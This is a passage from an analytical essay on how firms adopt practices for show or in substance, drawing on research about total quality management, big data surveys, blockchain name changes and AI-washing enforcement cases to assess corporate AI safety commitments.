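| Deceit | They know that their public claim is false | Internal records contradict the claim | Inspections and penalties |
| Incapacity | They know that the practice falls short and want to fix it | Failed attempts, or requests for staff and better methods | Money, skills or time |

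Incapacity turns into deceit if managers learn that a safeguard doesn't work and keep advertising it.

### Five questions to ask

Ceremonial adoption earns legitimacy and leaves decisions unchanged, whereas substantive adoption changes decisions, spending or outcomes. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Has the practice ever changed a decision? Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, suggest asking managers for one case in the past year in which internal doubt changed how the firm deployed AI. Delays and redesigns should count as well as refusals. A small firm with two AI tools might honestly have no example.
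2. What does it cost? The cost may be money, staff time, computing power or lost sales. High spending alone proves little, because firms also pay for ceremony. Meyer and Rowan's example is a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner for the prestige.
3. Who can stop a project? The firm should be able to name somebody, and to say who can overrule that person and whether their bonus depends on the launch.
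4. Can outsiders check it? They need to see whether the practice works as well as whether it takes place. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* argues that firms expect decoupling to cost them less when outsiders can't assess the technology.
5. What follows a breach? A launch might stop, a manager might lose a bonus, or a customer might get compensation. If nothing happens, staff will learn that they can ignore the rule.

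Nobody has shown that firms with good answers to these questions have fewer accidents. The questions also work better for gaps between policy and practice than for gaps between means and ends, as some harder cases show.

### Four hard cases

A policy without a budget can be substantive. Suppose an insurer bans its staff from pasting medical records into outside chatbots, and its IT department blocks the websites in an afternoon. The ban needs no budget to change what staff do, and they give up a convenient tool. If the insurer also promised to test every claims model for bias but gave nobody the job, the missing budget would matter much more, because such tests need data and skilled people. Ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study sometimes had to persuade product teams to fund this work from the teams' project budgets. It therefore makes sense to compare a policy's budget with what the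 policy requires.

A review board that has never refused a project may be ceremonial, or it may have reviewed too few projects to meet one that deserved refusal. Suppose one project in 20 deserves refusal and the board always refuses it. The chance of no refusals in n projects is then 0.95^n, which is about 60% for 10 projects, 13% for 40 and under 1% for 100. The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence of a ceremonial board after 10 projects, but needs an explanation after 100.

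A board with no refusals on record may still change decisions, because teams may drop or fix their worst ideas when they expect it to object. To find out, an outsider could compare early proposals with the approved versions, count the projects that teams withdrew, and check how many launches never went to the board. If the board has no power to refuse, or executives routinely overrule it, its role is more likely to be ceremonial.

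A diligent audit of the wrong risk is harder to detect with the five questions. Facebook's delivery of job advertisements comes close to an example. According to Blasco-Arcas and Lee, Meta had restricted how advertisers could target people. But Facebook's own algorithm then showed advertisements for mechanic jobs almost exclusively to men and those for preschool teaching jobs almost exclusively to women. A Dutch human rights body found discrimination in 2025, and its French counterpart reached the same conclusion four months later.

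Meta's restrictions changed what advertisers could do, so they were more than ceremonial, but they didn't cover the part of the system that caused the harm. A firm in this position could give good answers about decisions, costs and authority and still fail to prevent harm. An auditor who only confirmed that the restrictions were in place would have found no problem. Only the question about outside checks would be likely to expose the failure, and only if outsiders could examine who saw the advertisements.

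In the last case, an organisation makes a public promise before it can keep it. New York City published an AI action plan in October 2023 that promised accountability, fairness and transparency and created a post to oversee them. By early 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, reports had revealed that a city chatbot for small-business owners tended to give misleading advice. A company could easily do the same.

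A new promise will do badly on the first question because it has had no time to change a decision. Outsiders can learn more from what the organisation does in the meantime. If it can't yet test its chatbot properly, it could delay the launch, limit the chatbot to topics that staff have checked, or publish a date for the missing tests. An organisation that launches anyway and sets no date has given up almost nothing, and outsiders have little reason to expect more from it later.

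### When empty talk becomes binding

Some researchers object that even empty promises can do good. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that differences between a firm's words and actions can stimulate improvement. They see talking about an ideal as a kind of action that can help bring about change even if the firm doesn't fully live up to the ideal. For example, employees might quote the promise in a meeting, or a customer might ask for evidence. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote that displays of confidence lead staff to commit to making things work behind the scenes.

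Recoupling means bringing policies, practices and outcomes back together. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed were attempting this, and one observed that their team would never have formed without some support from leadership. A company that sets up a team for show may therefore hire people who take the job seriously. But the interviews also show that such efforts are fragile. One interviewee left a company after starting its AI ethics initiatives because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower and had no protection.

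Empty talk can also make it easier for a company to abandon a commitment. A promise that the company can easily rewrite does little to constrain it, and *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites the argument that unenforceable ethical statements hide departures from earlier promises of openness and collaboration.

A firm is most likely to keep a safety promise when the promise is specific, someone inside has the authority to insist on it, and customers, investors or regulators can notice a breach and respond. If a developer promises to publish outside test results within 30 days of every release, critics can check whether it met the deadline. They can check almost nothing about a statement like "we take safety seriously." Firms are also more likely to keep promises that require little sacrifice, such as publishing results they already have, than promises to give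 up six months of sales while competitors carry on.

Critics can discourage useful promises by punishing every shortfall equally. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019), in *Timely hypocrisy*, note that people now take all sorts of inconsistencies as signs of hypocrisy. A firm that expects this might promise only what it already does. Critics could instead accept an ambitious promise and ask for a deadline, a budget and a temporary safeguard.

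Recoupling also takes time, which matters more for some AI risks than for others. If a shop's chatbot gives poor advice about refunds, the shop can compensate customers and improve the chatbot over a year. If a developer releases a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it may not be able to repair the harm afterwards, so it needs safeguards before the release. A promise to have safeguards ready "before AGI" is especially weak, because companies define AGI differently and the developer could decide that the deadline hasn't arrived.

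## Total quality management: what a fashion did to practice

A company's policies are easy to collect, but finding out whether staff follow them requires asking people inside the company. Researchers did this for the total quality management (TQM) programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, and also tracked what happened to adopters' profits, reputations and executive pay. TQM had real substance, and some firms seem to have benefited greatly from it, but many others adopted little more than the name.

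### What TQM asked of a firm

Easton and Jarrell (1998), in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, examined whether TQM improved companies' results, so they needed a definition that excluded firms that merely talked about quality. They drew on the criteria for the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987. *So, Is It Really TQM?*, by Reshef, lists the nine parts of their definition. A firm must treat its work as a set of processes, improve them systematically, and do so in every department, including product development. It must define quality by customers' needs and base decisions on data. It must also train employees and include them in improvement teams, have departments work on problems together, and involve suppliers. Finally, managers at all levels must regard this way of working as critical to the firm's ability to compete.

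Suppose a hospital's blood test results keep arriving late. Under TQM, a team of nurses, porters and laboratory staff might spend a month recording how long each step takes and find that samples wait longest on the ward to be collected. They would change the collection rounds, then keep measuring in case the delay came back. Another hospital might send its managers on a quality course and appoint a director of quality without changing the collection rounds.

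Both hospitals could say they had TQM. Reshef asks whether a firm needs all nine parts to make that claim, but nothing stopped a firm from making it with two or three. By 1995 this worried supporters of the method. Kolesar (1995), in *Partial Quality Management*, described a serious gap between the TQM firms espoused and what they implemented, and thought it threatened the whole quality movement in the United States. MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice* names Xerox, Motorola and Ford among the well-known successes, but reports that companies more often made some real improvements before their programmes fell apart.

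### How many firms had the substance

Easton and Jarrell's search for firms to study produced a rough measure of this gap. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000), which later used the same sample, describes how the two researchers assembled it. They searched annual reports for specific methods, such as statistical process control, and for the word "quality" within five words of "vice president" or "director". They also looked for firms that had announced quality awards, received a site visit for the Baldrige award, or employed one of its examiners. After reviewing more than 500 firms, they approached 207 that they believed had TQM.

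Easton had been a senior examiner for the Baldrige award. He interviewed a top manager at each participating firm, usually the vice president or director of quality, and asked in detail how far the programme reached.

| Stage | Firms removed | Firms left |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers believe the firm has TQM | | 207 |
| The firm declines to take part | 14 | 193 |
| The firm turns out to have no TQM system | 17 | 176 |
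| The researchers judge the programme inadequate | 53 | 123 |
| Performance data are missing | 15 | 108 |

Of the 193 firms that didn't decline, 70 (36%) had either no TQM or too little of it to count. The 14 that declined make little difference to this share. Including them would make it 34% of 207 if they all had serious programmes, or 41% if none did.

Saying that all 70 firms had the name without the substance would be slightly unfair. A firm that mentioned just-in-time manufacturing in its annual report might never have claimed to have TQM, and the researchers could have guessed wrong. Without the 17 firms that had no system, the share is 53 out of 176, or 30%. The standard was also demanding. A firm had to have made "serious efforts" in a majority of its business, so one with an excellent programme in two of its six divisions would presumably have failed.

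Other features of the search probably made the share too low. The managers Easton interviewed were often in charge of the programmes he was judging, so they had reason to make them sound good. The 207 firms were also the most promising of more than 500, and empty programmes may have been more common among the rest. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate for large American firms with strong public signs of TQM, but it does not separate firms that were pretending from those that had tried and failed.

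### What serious implementers gained

The 108 firms in Easton and Jarrell's final sample started TQM between 1981 and 1991. They compared each firm with a benchmark meant to estimate how it would have performed without TQM. The firms beat their benchmarks on both accounting measures and stock returns, and those with more advanced TQM systems improved more. Easton and Jarrell also tested whether job cuts explained the gains, and the data did not support that explanation.

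Firms with more advanced TQM systems gained more than firms with less advanced ones, which is useful evidence that TQM had an effect. But good managers might both take TQM further and earn higher profits for other reasons, and no benchmark based on company accounts can fully rule this out.

Firms that won quality awards also did well. *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) compared winners with similar firms from six years before their first award to three years after it. Over those ten years, the change in operating income was on average 107% higher for winners than for the comparison firms. The median difference was 48%. An average so far above the median usually means that a few winners did much better than the rest, so the median is the better guide to a typical winner's gain.

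Their share prices took a long time to benefit. In *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (Hendricks and Singhal, 2001), winners' shares did no better than those of similar firms during the five years when the firms were implementing TQM. Over the next five years, they did 38% to 46% better, depending on the comparison group. A chief executive who judged TQM by the share price after four years might well have dropped it.

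But award winners may have been better companies to begin with. *TQM and Performance* (Corredor and Goñi, 2010) cites a 2004 finding by York and Miree that winners were already outperforming their competitors financially before they adopted TQM. If so, part of TQM's apparent benefit is just the difference between strong firms and ordinary ones. In Corredor and Goñi's own Spanish data, future winners were ahead on only one of several measures, return on assets, and only by a loose statistical standard. A head start probably explains some of the gains but not all. TQM seems to have helped firms that carried it out thoroughly, though they had to wait years for most of the benefit.

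### Early and late adopters

Many organisation theorists think innovations like TQM spread in two stages. Early adopters use the innovation to solve a problem. Once enough organisations have adopted it, the rest follow to avoid looking backward. The standard source for this model is Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935.

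*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) tested a version of this model on more than 2,700 American hospitals, using a survey and archival records. It examined both when each hospital adopted TQM and what kind it put in place. Early adopters tailored TQM to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to install the same standard practices as other hospitals and gained legitimacy from doing so. For example, a hospital with slow blood tests would be tailoring TQM if it put most of its effort into the laboratory, and conforming if it set up the same committees and courses as everyone else.

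The researchers also had data on each hospital's alliances and on which hospitals belonged to the same system. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the study, they expected these connections to make early adopters conform less, because they could learn from partners with TQM how to adapt it, and late adopters conform more, because they would feel pressure to do what their partners did. The results supported this. Knowing other users of a method therefore doesn't always help an organisation use it well, because what it learns from them depends on whether they are still experimenting.

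Staw and Epstein note that the study measured the hospitals' legitimacy partly by the ratings of a national accreditation organisation, which can do a hospital serious damage. They also point out that this limits what the study can show about other industries. Hospitals and banks have to satisfy regulators and accreditors, while a shampoo maker is much freer to ignore a fashion.

Corredor and Goñi found a similar split in Spain. They matched each of 80 firms that won quality prizes between 1997 and 2003 with nine firms of similar size in the same industry, and compared their accounts from 1994 to 2006. Across all the winners, they found no significant change in performance. But firms that won from 1997 to 2000 improved on five of seven measures in the year after the prize, including return on assets and value added per employee, while those that won from 2001 to 2003 improved on none.

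This is weaker support for the two-stage model than it looks. "Early" here means early among Spanish prizewinners, many years after American firms had started TQM. Corredor and Goñi also dated firms by when they won their prize, and a firm might have begun its programme long before that. They estimated the effects for the two groups separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the gains differed. The later group might have had a smaller gain that the data couldn't detect.

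### Hope of gain and fear of loss

None of these results shows why the organisations adopted TQM. A late adopter that copied the standard form may have wanted legitimacy, or it may have wanted to cut costs and assumed that the standard form was the best way to do so. Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss studied the motives of American hospitals that adopted TQM in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009).

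Kennedy and Fiss separated two distinctions that the two-stage model tends to merge. The first is whether an organisation adopts for economic reasons, such as lower costs, or social ones, such as reputation. The second is whether it sees adoption as a chance to gain something or a way to avoid losing something. Combining them gives four possible motives. A hospital might hope to save money, fear losing patients to a cheaper competitor, hope to become known as a leader, or fear looking out of date.

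Kennedy and Fiss argued that economic and social motives coexist, so the same hospital could want both lower costs and a better reputation. They linked early adoption to seeking gains and later adoption to avoiding losses. An early adopter may therefore want prestige and a late adopter may be worried about money, unlike in the simpler account where early adopters want results and late adopters want approval.

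How thoroughly a hospital carries out TQM could depend on what its managers fear. Managers who fear looking out of date can stop once they have a committee and a director of quality, but those who fear losing patients to a cheaper competitor have to cut costs, which means changing how people work.

The two hospital studies can be reconciled. Westphal and colleagues showed what late adopters did and what resulted, while Kennedy and Fiss looked at what adopters wanted. Managers at a late-adopting hospital could sincerely want to cut costs, care little about appearances, and still end up with the standard committees and courses, because by then consultants and neighbouring hospitals were offering a ready-made version.

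### Admiration and higher pay

Staw and Epstein studied what 100 of the largest American industrial companies and their chief executives got from being associated with popular management techniques. Their design is useful because it separates being known for a technique from using it.

To measure what each firm was known for, they searched newspapers and magazines for articles that mentioned the firm together with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They chose the search terms carefully, because "teams" alone would also have returned sports articles. They then calculated two scores, exposure and focus. Exposure is the number of such articles relative to the size of the firm. Focus is the share of all articles about the firm that mentioned one of the techniques, and it averaged about 2%. A firm with a busy publicity department could raise its exposure fairly easily, but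 raising its focus would be harder, because a larger share of coverage for the techniques leaves a smaller share for its products and earnings.

To measure actual use, Staw and Epstein checked whether each of their 100 firms was among the 108 that Easton and Jarrell had judged to be serious about TQM. Thirty-six were. Being on that list had a correlation of only about 0.4 with either press score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Press coverage was therefore a limited guide to which companies practised TQM.

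Firms associated with the techniques did not perform better financially. Those with higher focus scores in 1994 did somewhat worse in 1995, after allowing for size and industry. Neither press scores nor serious use of TQM made a significant difference over three to five years.

This last result is compatible with the gains that Easton and Jarrell found in a sample that included the same 36 firms, as well as with no gain at all. Staw and Epstein measured change from 1991 to 1995, but most of these firms had started TQM in the late 1980s, so any early gains were already in the starting figures. Some of the 64 comparison firms may also have had TQM without Easton and Jarrell knowing about it. The sample of 100 firms was also small, so although the estimated effect of TQM was positive, the margin of error runs from a modest loss to a gain of about half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial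 improvement.

The effects on reputation were much clearer. Staw and Epstein used *Fortune* magazine's survey of the most admired companies, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate firms in industries they know. Firms that had implemented TQM scored about a third of a point higher in 1995 than would be expected from their size, performance and earlier reputation. This is a noticeable difference, since the average score was 6.67 and most firms were within a point or so of it. Press exposure and use of TQM each improved a firm's reputation when Staw and Epstein held the other constant.

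The techniques raised firms' ratings for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness or use of assets. Analysts can look up a company's finances, whereas the quality of its management is largely a matter of opinion. Executives from the same industry, whom one might expect to know what their competitors were really doing, were about as impressed as the analysts.

Chief executives' salary and bonus, which averaged about $2.2 million in 1995, rose with their firm's press exposure and, over time, with its use of TQM. Financial performance had little effect on salary and bonus. Long-term pay, such as stock options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest that boards use long-term pay to tie chief executives to results, and salary and bonus to express confidence in them. They also tested whether boards were rewarding chief executives for improving the firm's reputation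 and found little sign of it, so boards seem to have treated the techniques themselves as evidence of a good leader.

A chief executive could therefore gain from TQM long before the firm did, and perhaps even if the firm never did. Staw and Epstein say their data don't show whether anyone adopted TQM for this reason. Still, the incentives favoured publicity, since getting into the newspapers with a quality programme might take a few months, while a serious programme took years and disrupted every department.

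### How success stories drove out reports of trouble

Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, explains why managers considering TQM often didn't hear about programmes that were struggling. He studied TQM in five organisations through interviews, documents and observation. According to Talking About Organizations' *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, an introduction to the study, he picked cases that had little in common, including government bodies and businesses. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* gives the number of interviews as 9 to 16 per organisation.

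Zbaracki describes a cycle in which managers hear stories about companies that succeeded with TQM and use them to design and justify their own programmes. The programmes then run into difficulties, as some people don't understand what TQM is and others find the statistical methods intimidating. When managers describe their programmes to others, they select from these mixed experiences and tell another success story. Other managers hear it, and the public discussion of TQM becomes more positive than the experience of the people using it.

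Conference talks can make quality projects look more successful than they are, even if every speaker tells the truth. Suppose 50 companies each run ten projects, of which three succeed, and each company presents only its successes. The audience could hear 150 accurate stories of success and none of failure, although 70% of the projects failed. A manager who heard those talks would naturally expect most projects to work.

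In the five organisations Zbaracki studied, the gap between talk and practice widened over time, and in some, workers ended up with little idea of what TQM was. Five cases can't show how common this was, especially since he chose them for their variety. But his account fits Easton and Jarrell's finding that 53 of the firms they approached had inadequate programmes despite looking committed from outside.

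The US Department of Commerce also promoted quality with success stories. Its press releases reported that a portfolio of Baldrige award winners had returned 92%, compared with 33% for the S&P 500. Lee and co-authors at the University of Michigan-Dearborn and elsewhere re-examined the claim and found that it depended on how they measured risk, and that the advantage disappeared over a longer period. Hendricks and Singhal did find a long-run advantage, but they studied winners of quality awards in general and compared them with similar firms. The department may have been right that quality improves returns, but its portfolio was poor evidence for that.

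### What carries over to AI safety

TQM gives good reason to distrust public signs of safety practice. Easton and Jarrell had to discard about a third of their initial list, and counting responsible AI policies, AI ethics officers or passages in annual reports produces the same kind of list. The one-third figure does not carry over to AI safety. Empty programmes might be more common there, because results are harder to see than TQM's defect rates, or less common in industries where regulators inspect. Their method would transfer better. Former safety testers or auditors could interview the people who run AI safety programmes at firms with strong public signs of them, and record how many programmes cover most of the firm's AI systems.

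Staw and Epstein's study could also be repeated with press coverage of responsible AI. They found that popular techniques improved firms' ratings on qualities that observers could not easily check. Protection against severe harm from AI is at least as hard to check, so a firm could probably get a lot of credit for a programme that does little. Its board might then reward the chief executive for it, as boards seem to have done with TQM.

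The distinction between hope and fear matters for AGI narratives because they often rely on fear. A warning that competitors will leave a firm behind could lead it to adopt AI in a hurry, and a warning about lawsuits could lead it to adopt safety controls. Safety work is hard to present as an opportunity because its purpose is to avoid losses, so it may matter a good deal which loss managers have in mind. A published policy may be enough to reassure managers who mainly fear looking careless, but those who fear an expensive accident need controls that work. This is only an inference, but researchers could test it by asking managers what they were afraid of and checking what their programmes do.

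The comparison with TQM is weakest on the question of who benefits. TQM was meant to raise the profits of the firm that adopted it, and it seems to have done so for serious adopters. Some safety work is similar. A bank that corrects its chatbot's mistakes will keep more of its customers, so it has its own reasons to do the work properly. But if a developer delays a model for six months to make it less useful for creating a pathogen, most of the people it protects will never buy anything from it, and competitors may take its customers in the meantime. The stock market took about five years to reward firms that were serious about TQM, and it may never reward a developer for this kind of safety work unless laws, insurers or large customers make the work worthwhile.

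So profit is the wrong test of a safety programme. Even with TQM, much of the benefit may not have shown up in profits. Staw and Epstein cite research crediting quality programmes with clearly improving American products, including cars and computer chips. When every carmaker improves, none gains an advantage over the others, but drivers still get better cars. Similarly, a safety practice that every developer adopted might prevent a great deal of harm without raising any developer's profits.

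A hospital that tailored TQM to its own needs had every reason to keep the parts that worked. When the benefits go to other people, a firm that tailors a safety standard may be tempted to drop the parts that cost it most, whether or not they work. Copying the standard form, which looks like conformity in the hospital study, could therefore be the safer choice, provided somebody has tested the standard. An early adopter with its own version would deserve closer inspection.

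Zbaracki's circle of success stories is likely to be worse in AI safety than it was in TQM. A hospital could count its late blood tests before and after a project, and a sceptical manager could ask for the numbers. An AI developer has no count of the disasters it has prevented. Much of what it can learn comes from failed tests and near misses, which managers have most reason to leave out when they describe a programme to others.

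## Big data and blockchain: what a label was worth

Companies known for TQM won admiration whether or not it raised their profits. Announcing a fashionable technology can bring rewards even faster, because investors can bid up a company's shares within hours. Finance researchers have measured this effect for companies that took internet names in the late 1990s and for companies that announced an interest in blockchain around 2017. Big data became popular between those two periods, and the best record of it is a long-running survey of large companies on whether they have become "data-driven".

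### How big data lost its name

Big data means collecting and analysing very large amounts of digital information, often in real time. A supermarket might combine years of loyalty card records with weather forecasts to decide how much ice cream to send to each shop. *Big Data viewed through the lens of management fashion theory* (Madsen and Stenheim, 2016) dates the idea to the late 1990s and its very rapid rise to 2011 and 2012. The paper finds that big data has several hallmarks of a management fashion, but suggests it might last longer than most.

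Many of the people who promoted big data were fashion setters in Abrahamson's sense. *When data became big* (Pentzold and Knorr, 2023) analysed 630 passages from 17 popular books published between 2013 and 2017. Consultants, analysts and entrepreneurs wrote many of the books, and all but two of the books were favourable. The writers described places where firms already used huge data sets, then suggested that the same transformation would soon reach everyone else and was inescapable. Pentzold and Knorr chose the books for their influence, so the sample doesn't represent everything published on the subject.

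The term "big data" went out of use while the technology spread. Pentzold and Knorr point out that it isn't in the index of Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 bestseller about companies' use of personal data, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The World Economic Forum's *Is big data just a fad?* (2015) had predicted that people would stop talking about big data once the methods became routine, as had happened with "management information systems". A follow-up study by Madsen and colleagues, covering 2016 to 2025, concluded that firms had built big data methods into their AI and analytics systems and that the label had lost its prominence.

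### Were the firms data-driven?

Randy Bean, a business adviser, has surveyed senior data executives at large companies since 2012. He called it the Big Data and AI Executive Survey in 2019, but by 2026 it was the AI & Data Leadership Executive Benchmark Survey, with AI moved to the front and "Big" dropped. The table shows the percentage of organisations whose executives answered yes to each question, where available.

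| Year | Created a data-driven organisation | Appointed a chief data officer | Have well-established data ethics policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | – | – |
| 2020 | 38 | – | – |
| 2021 | 24 | 65 | – |
| 2022 | 27 | 74 | 44 |
| 2023 | 24 | 83 | 40 |
| 2024 | 48 | 83 | 42 |
| 2025 | 37 | 84 | – |
| 2026 | – | 90 | – |

Firms found it much easier to appoint a chief data officer than to change how they made decisions. Only 12% had one in 2012. By 2023 more than four in five did, but fewer than a quarter called themselves data-driven, a smaller share than in 2019. SPE's *Companies Are Failing in Their Efforts To Become Data-Driven* (2019) called the 2019 results, from 64 executives, alarming.

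Yet 92% of the 116 organisations in Wavestone's *Delivering Business Value from Data and Analytics Investments* (2023) said their data investments had produced measurable value. Both answers could be honest, since one good pricing model can make money in a company that still takes most decisions by instinct. About 80% named culture, people and organisation as the main obstacle, but fewer than 2% made data literacy (teaching staff to understand data) their top investment priority.

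In the next survey the data-driven share doubled to 48%. Bean and the management writer Thomas Davenport credited generative AI in their foreword to Wavestone's *The State of Data and AI in Leading Companies 2024* (2024). So many large companies are unlikely to have changed how they worked in the year after ChatGPT became popular. About 90% of respondents ran their firm's data or AI work, and the new attention to that work may have made them more optimistic about it. Only 37% said their efforts to improve data quality had succeeded. A year later the data-driven share had fallen to 37%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Trends in AI and Data Science for 2025*.

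The companies surveyed also changed from year to year, with banks and insurers making up a shrinking share, so some of the rise and fall may reflect who answered. Still, the numbers are a reason to be cautious about asking executives whether they are "AI-first", because a change of mood could double the share who say yes with little change in practice.

### Privacy and data governance

According to Wavestone, leading banks appointed the first chief data officers after the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, mainly to deal with regulators. As the role spread, firms gave it more responsibility for growth. In 2020, 45% of organisations said its main focus was "defence", meaning regulation and efficiency. Bean's *2025 AI and data leadership* reports that by 2025, 80% said it was growth, innovation and transformation. A company could therefore have a chief data officer but nobody at that level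 whose main job was to prevent the misuse of data.

Organisations made no progress on data ethics policies over the three years for which figures exist. In 2024, 74% of organisations called data and AI ethics a top corporate priority, but only 42% had well-established policies and practices. The executives who reported this gap were often responsible for closing it, so they had little reason to exaggerate it.

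Privacy law put more pressure on firms than the fashion for big data did. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and requires firms to report many data breaches within 72 hours. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations. Firms had to obey these rules whether or not their managers still talked about big data. Bean's surveys can't show how much the law improved practice, partly because most of the companies surveyed are American and the questions don't separate legally required practices from voluntary ones.

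Firms report much faster progress on AI controls. The share with safeguards and guardrails for AI rose from 63% in 2024 to 78% in 2025, and *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale* (Werner, 2026) gives 89% for 2026. But these figures depend heavily on the survey's wording. "Guardrail" could mean a tested filter that stops a chatbot from revealing medical records, or a line in the staff handbook. In 2024, 63% of organisations had guardrails for generative AI, while only 42% had well-established policies for data and AI ethics.

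AI has also revived interest in the less exciting parts of big data. In the 2026 survey of nearly 110 companies, 93% of executives said interest in AI was leading them to give more attention to data, according to JD Supra's *The State of AI*. Gartner (2026) found that organisations with successful AI projects spent up to four times as much, as a share of revenue, as those with poor results on foundations such as data quality, governance and training. The spending may have helped, though well-run companies may also be better at both the foundations and the AI projects.

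By 2024 Wavestone was also telling these data executives that AGI "looms on the horizon", defining it as AI that outdoes the smartest human at every cognitive skill. In 2025, 16% of respondents expected AGI to be the most transformative form of AI, compared with 61% for generative AI. Bean doesn't report whether those 16% had better safeguards than the rest, a comparison that would help show whether AGI talk affects safety practice.

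### New names and share prices

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, companies could raise their share price by adding ".com" to their name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) found that shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement of the name change. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. They found no later decline and called the increase permanent, but they studied name changes from before the crash of 2000, so their results can only show that the gain lasted during the boom.

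Companies made similar announcements about blockchain two decades later. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and that no single participant can easily alter. Bitcoin runs on one, and its price rose from about $900 in January 2017 to more than $19,500 that December. Promoters expected companies to use blockchains for everything from tracking food to settling trades.

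In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin tested how investors responded. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), they searched every 8-K news filing from January 2009 to June 2018 and found 736 that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. These came from 224 companies, of which 82 had the data needed for the study.

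Cheng and colleagues then read each company's first blockchain announcement. They classed a company as "existing" if it had a track record in blockchain or a significant commitment to it, and as "speculative" if it had neither. An existing company might announce a product, while a speculative one might mention a vague plan or a new board member. Speculative companies made up 77% of the companies that made announcements and drove the surge in announcements after January 2017.

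Shares in speculative companies jumped, then lost most of the gain within 30 days. Shares in existing companies barely moved, probably because investors already knew about their work. The initial jump was larger when Bitcoin was doing well, which suggests that investors were responding to general excitement as well as to what the company had told them. With only 82 companies, the results are better evidence of the pattern than of its exact size.

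Two other studies also found gains. *I am a blockchain too* found an average gain of about 5% on the day for 713 announcements worldwide, with larger gains for small companies and speculative announcements. In *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021) found that companies investing in blockchain saw an initial rise of close to 13%, followed by reversals over the next three months. The price changes differed strikingly with credibility.

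The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea, a small American drinks company that announced on December 21, 2017, within days of Bitcoin's peak, that it would change its name to Long Blockchain. It planned to keep selling drinks while it looked for blockchain businesses to invest in. Its shares nearly tripled that day. In January it announced plans to buy bitcoin-mining machines and to sell new shares, but it soon dropped both. Nasdaq delisted the company in 2018. In 2021 the SEC revoked the registration of its shares because the blockchain business had never started operating. The SEC also charged three men that year with insider trading ahead of the announcement.

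### Why announcing pays sooner than building

Investors learn about a company's new name or plan at once, but may need years to find out whether the company can follow through. Until then, a company that is serious about a technology can look much the same as one that only uses its name.

Even a brief rise in the share price can be worth a lot to a company's owners if the company sells new shares while the price is high. Suppose a drinks company worth $20 million has 10 million shares at $2 each and wants to raise $4 million. It would normally have to sell 2 million new shares. If a new name alone pushes the price to $4, it needs to sell only 1 million. Once the excitement passes, the company is worth $24 million (the $20 million business plus $4 million in new cash), or about $2.18 a share. The new investors have lost about $1.8 million, and the original owners have gained the same amount.

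Building the technology takes money up front, and the project may still fail. In December 2017, ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, decided to replace CHESS, the system that records who owns shares and settles trades, with one that used a blockchain-style shared ledger. ASX postponed the launch several times. In November 2022, after an Accenture review found serious problems with the design, it stopped the project and wrote off about A$250 million before tax. Brokers and other firms had also spent money preparing for the change. A year later, ASX chose a conventional replacement from Tata Consultancy Services.

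Unlike Long Blockchain, ASX had committed staff, money and five years of work. Its adoption was substantive by most tests, but it still didn't produce a working system. The outside review changed a decision, but very late. In August 2024 Australia's securities regulator sued ASX, alleging it had misled investors in February 2022 by saying the project was on track. A company that has announced an ambitious project has reason to keep sounding confident after its engineers start to worry. An AI developer that has promised a launch date could face the same temptation when safety tests go badly.

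### AI washing

Elsayed distinguishes several forms of AI washing, including claiming to use AI where there is none, exaggerating how well a system works without people, and hiding its limitations. A company might call a simple set of rules "AI-powered", or advertise a service as fully autonomous while staff correct its mistakes. American authorities have brought cases over several of these practices.

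| Company and date | What it claimed | What the authorities said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | It had an AI trading platform | It misled investors about the platform | $310,000 in penalties |
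| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for staff to take orders | Most orders needed human help | No penalty |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Workers abroad completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |

The SEC brought all five cases, and federal prosecutors brought the criminal charges in the Nate case. Nate had raised more than $42 million from investors, so the money at stake can far exceed the penalties in the settled cases.

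Small penalties deter companies only if they expect to pay them. Suppose an investment adviser thinks an exaggerated claim will bring in $200,000 in fees and sees a one-in-ten chance of a $225,000 penalty. The expected penalty is only $22,500, so the claim looks profitable unless the adviser also fears lost clients, private lawsuits or prison. Those risks probably deter more than the penalty does, especially for a founder who has seen what happened at Nate.

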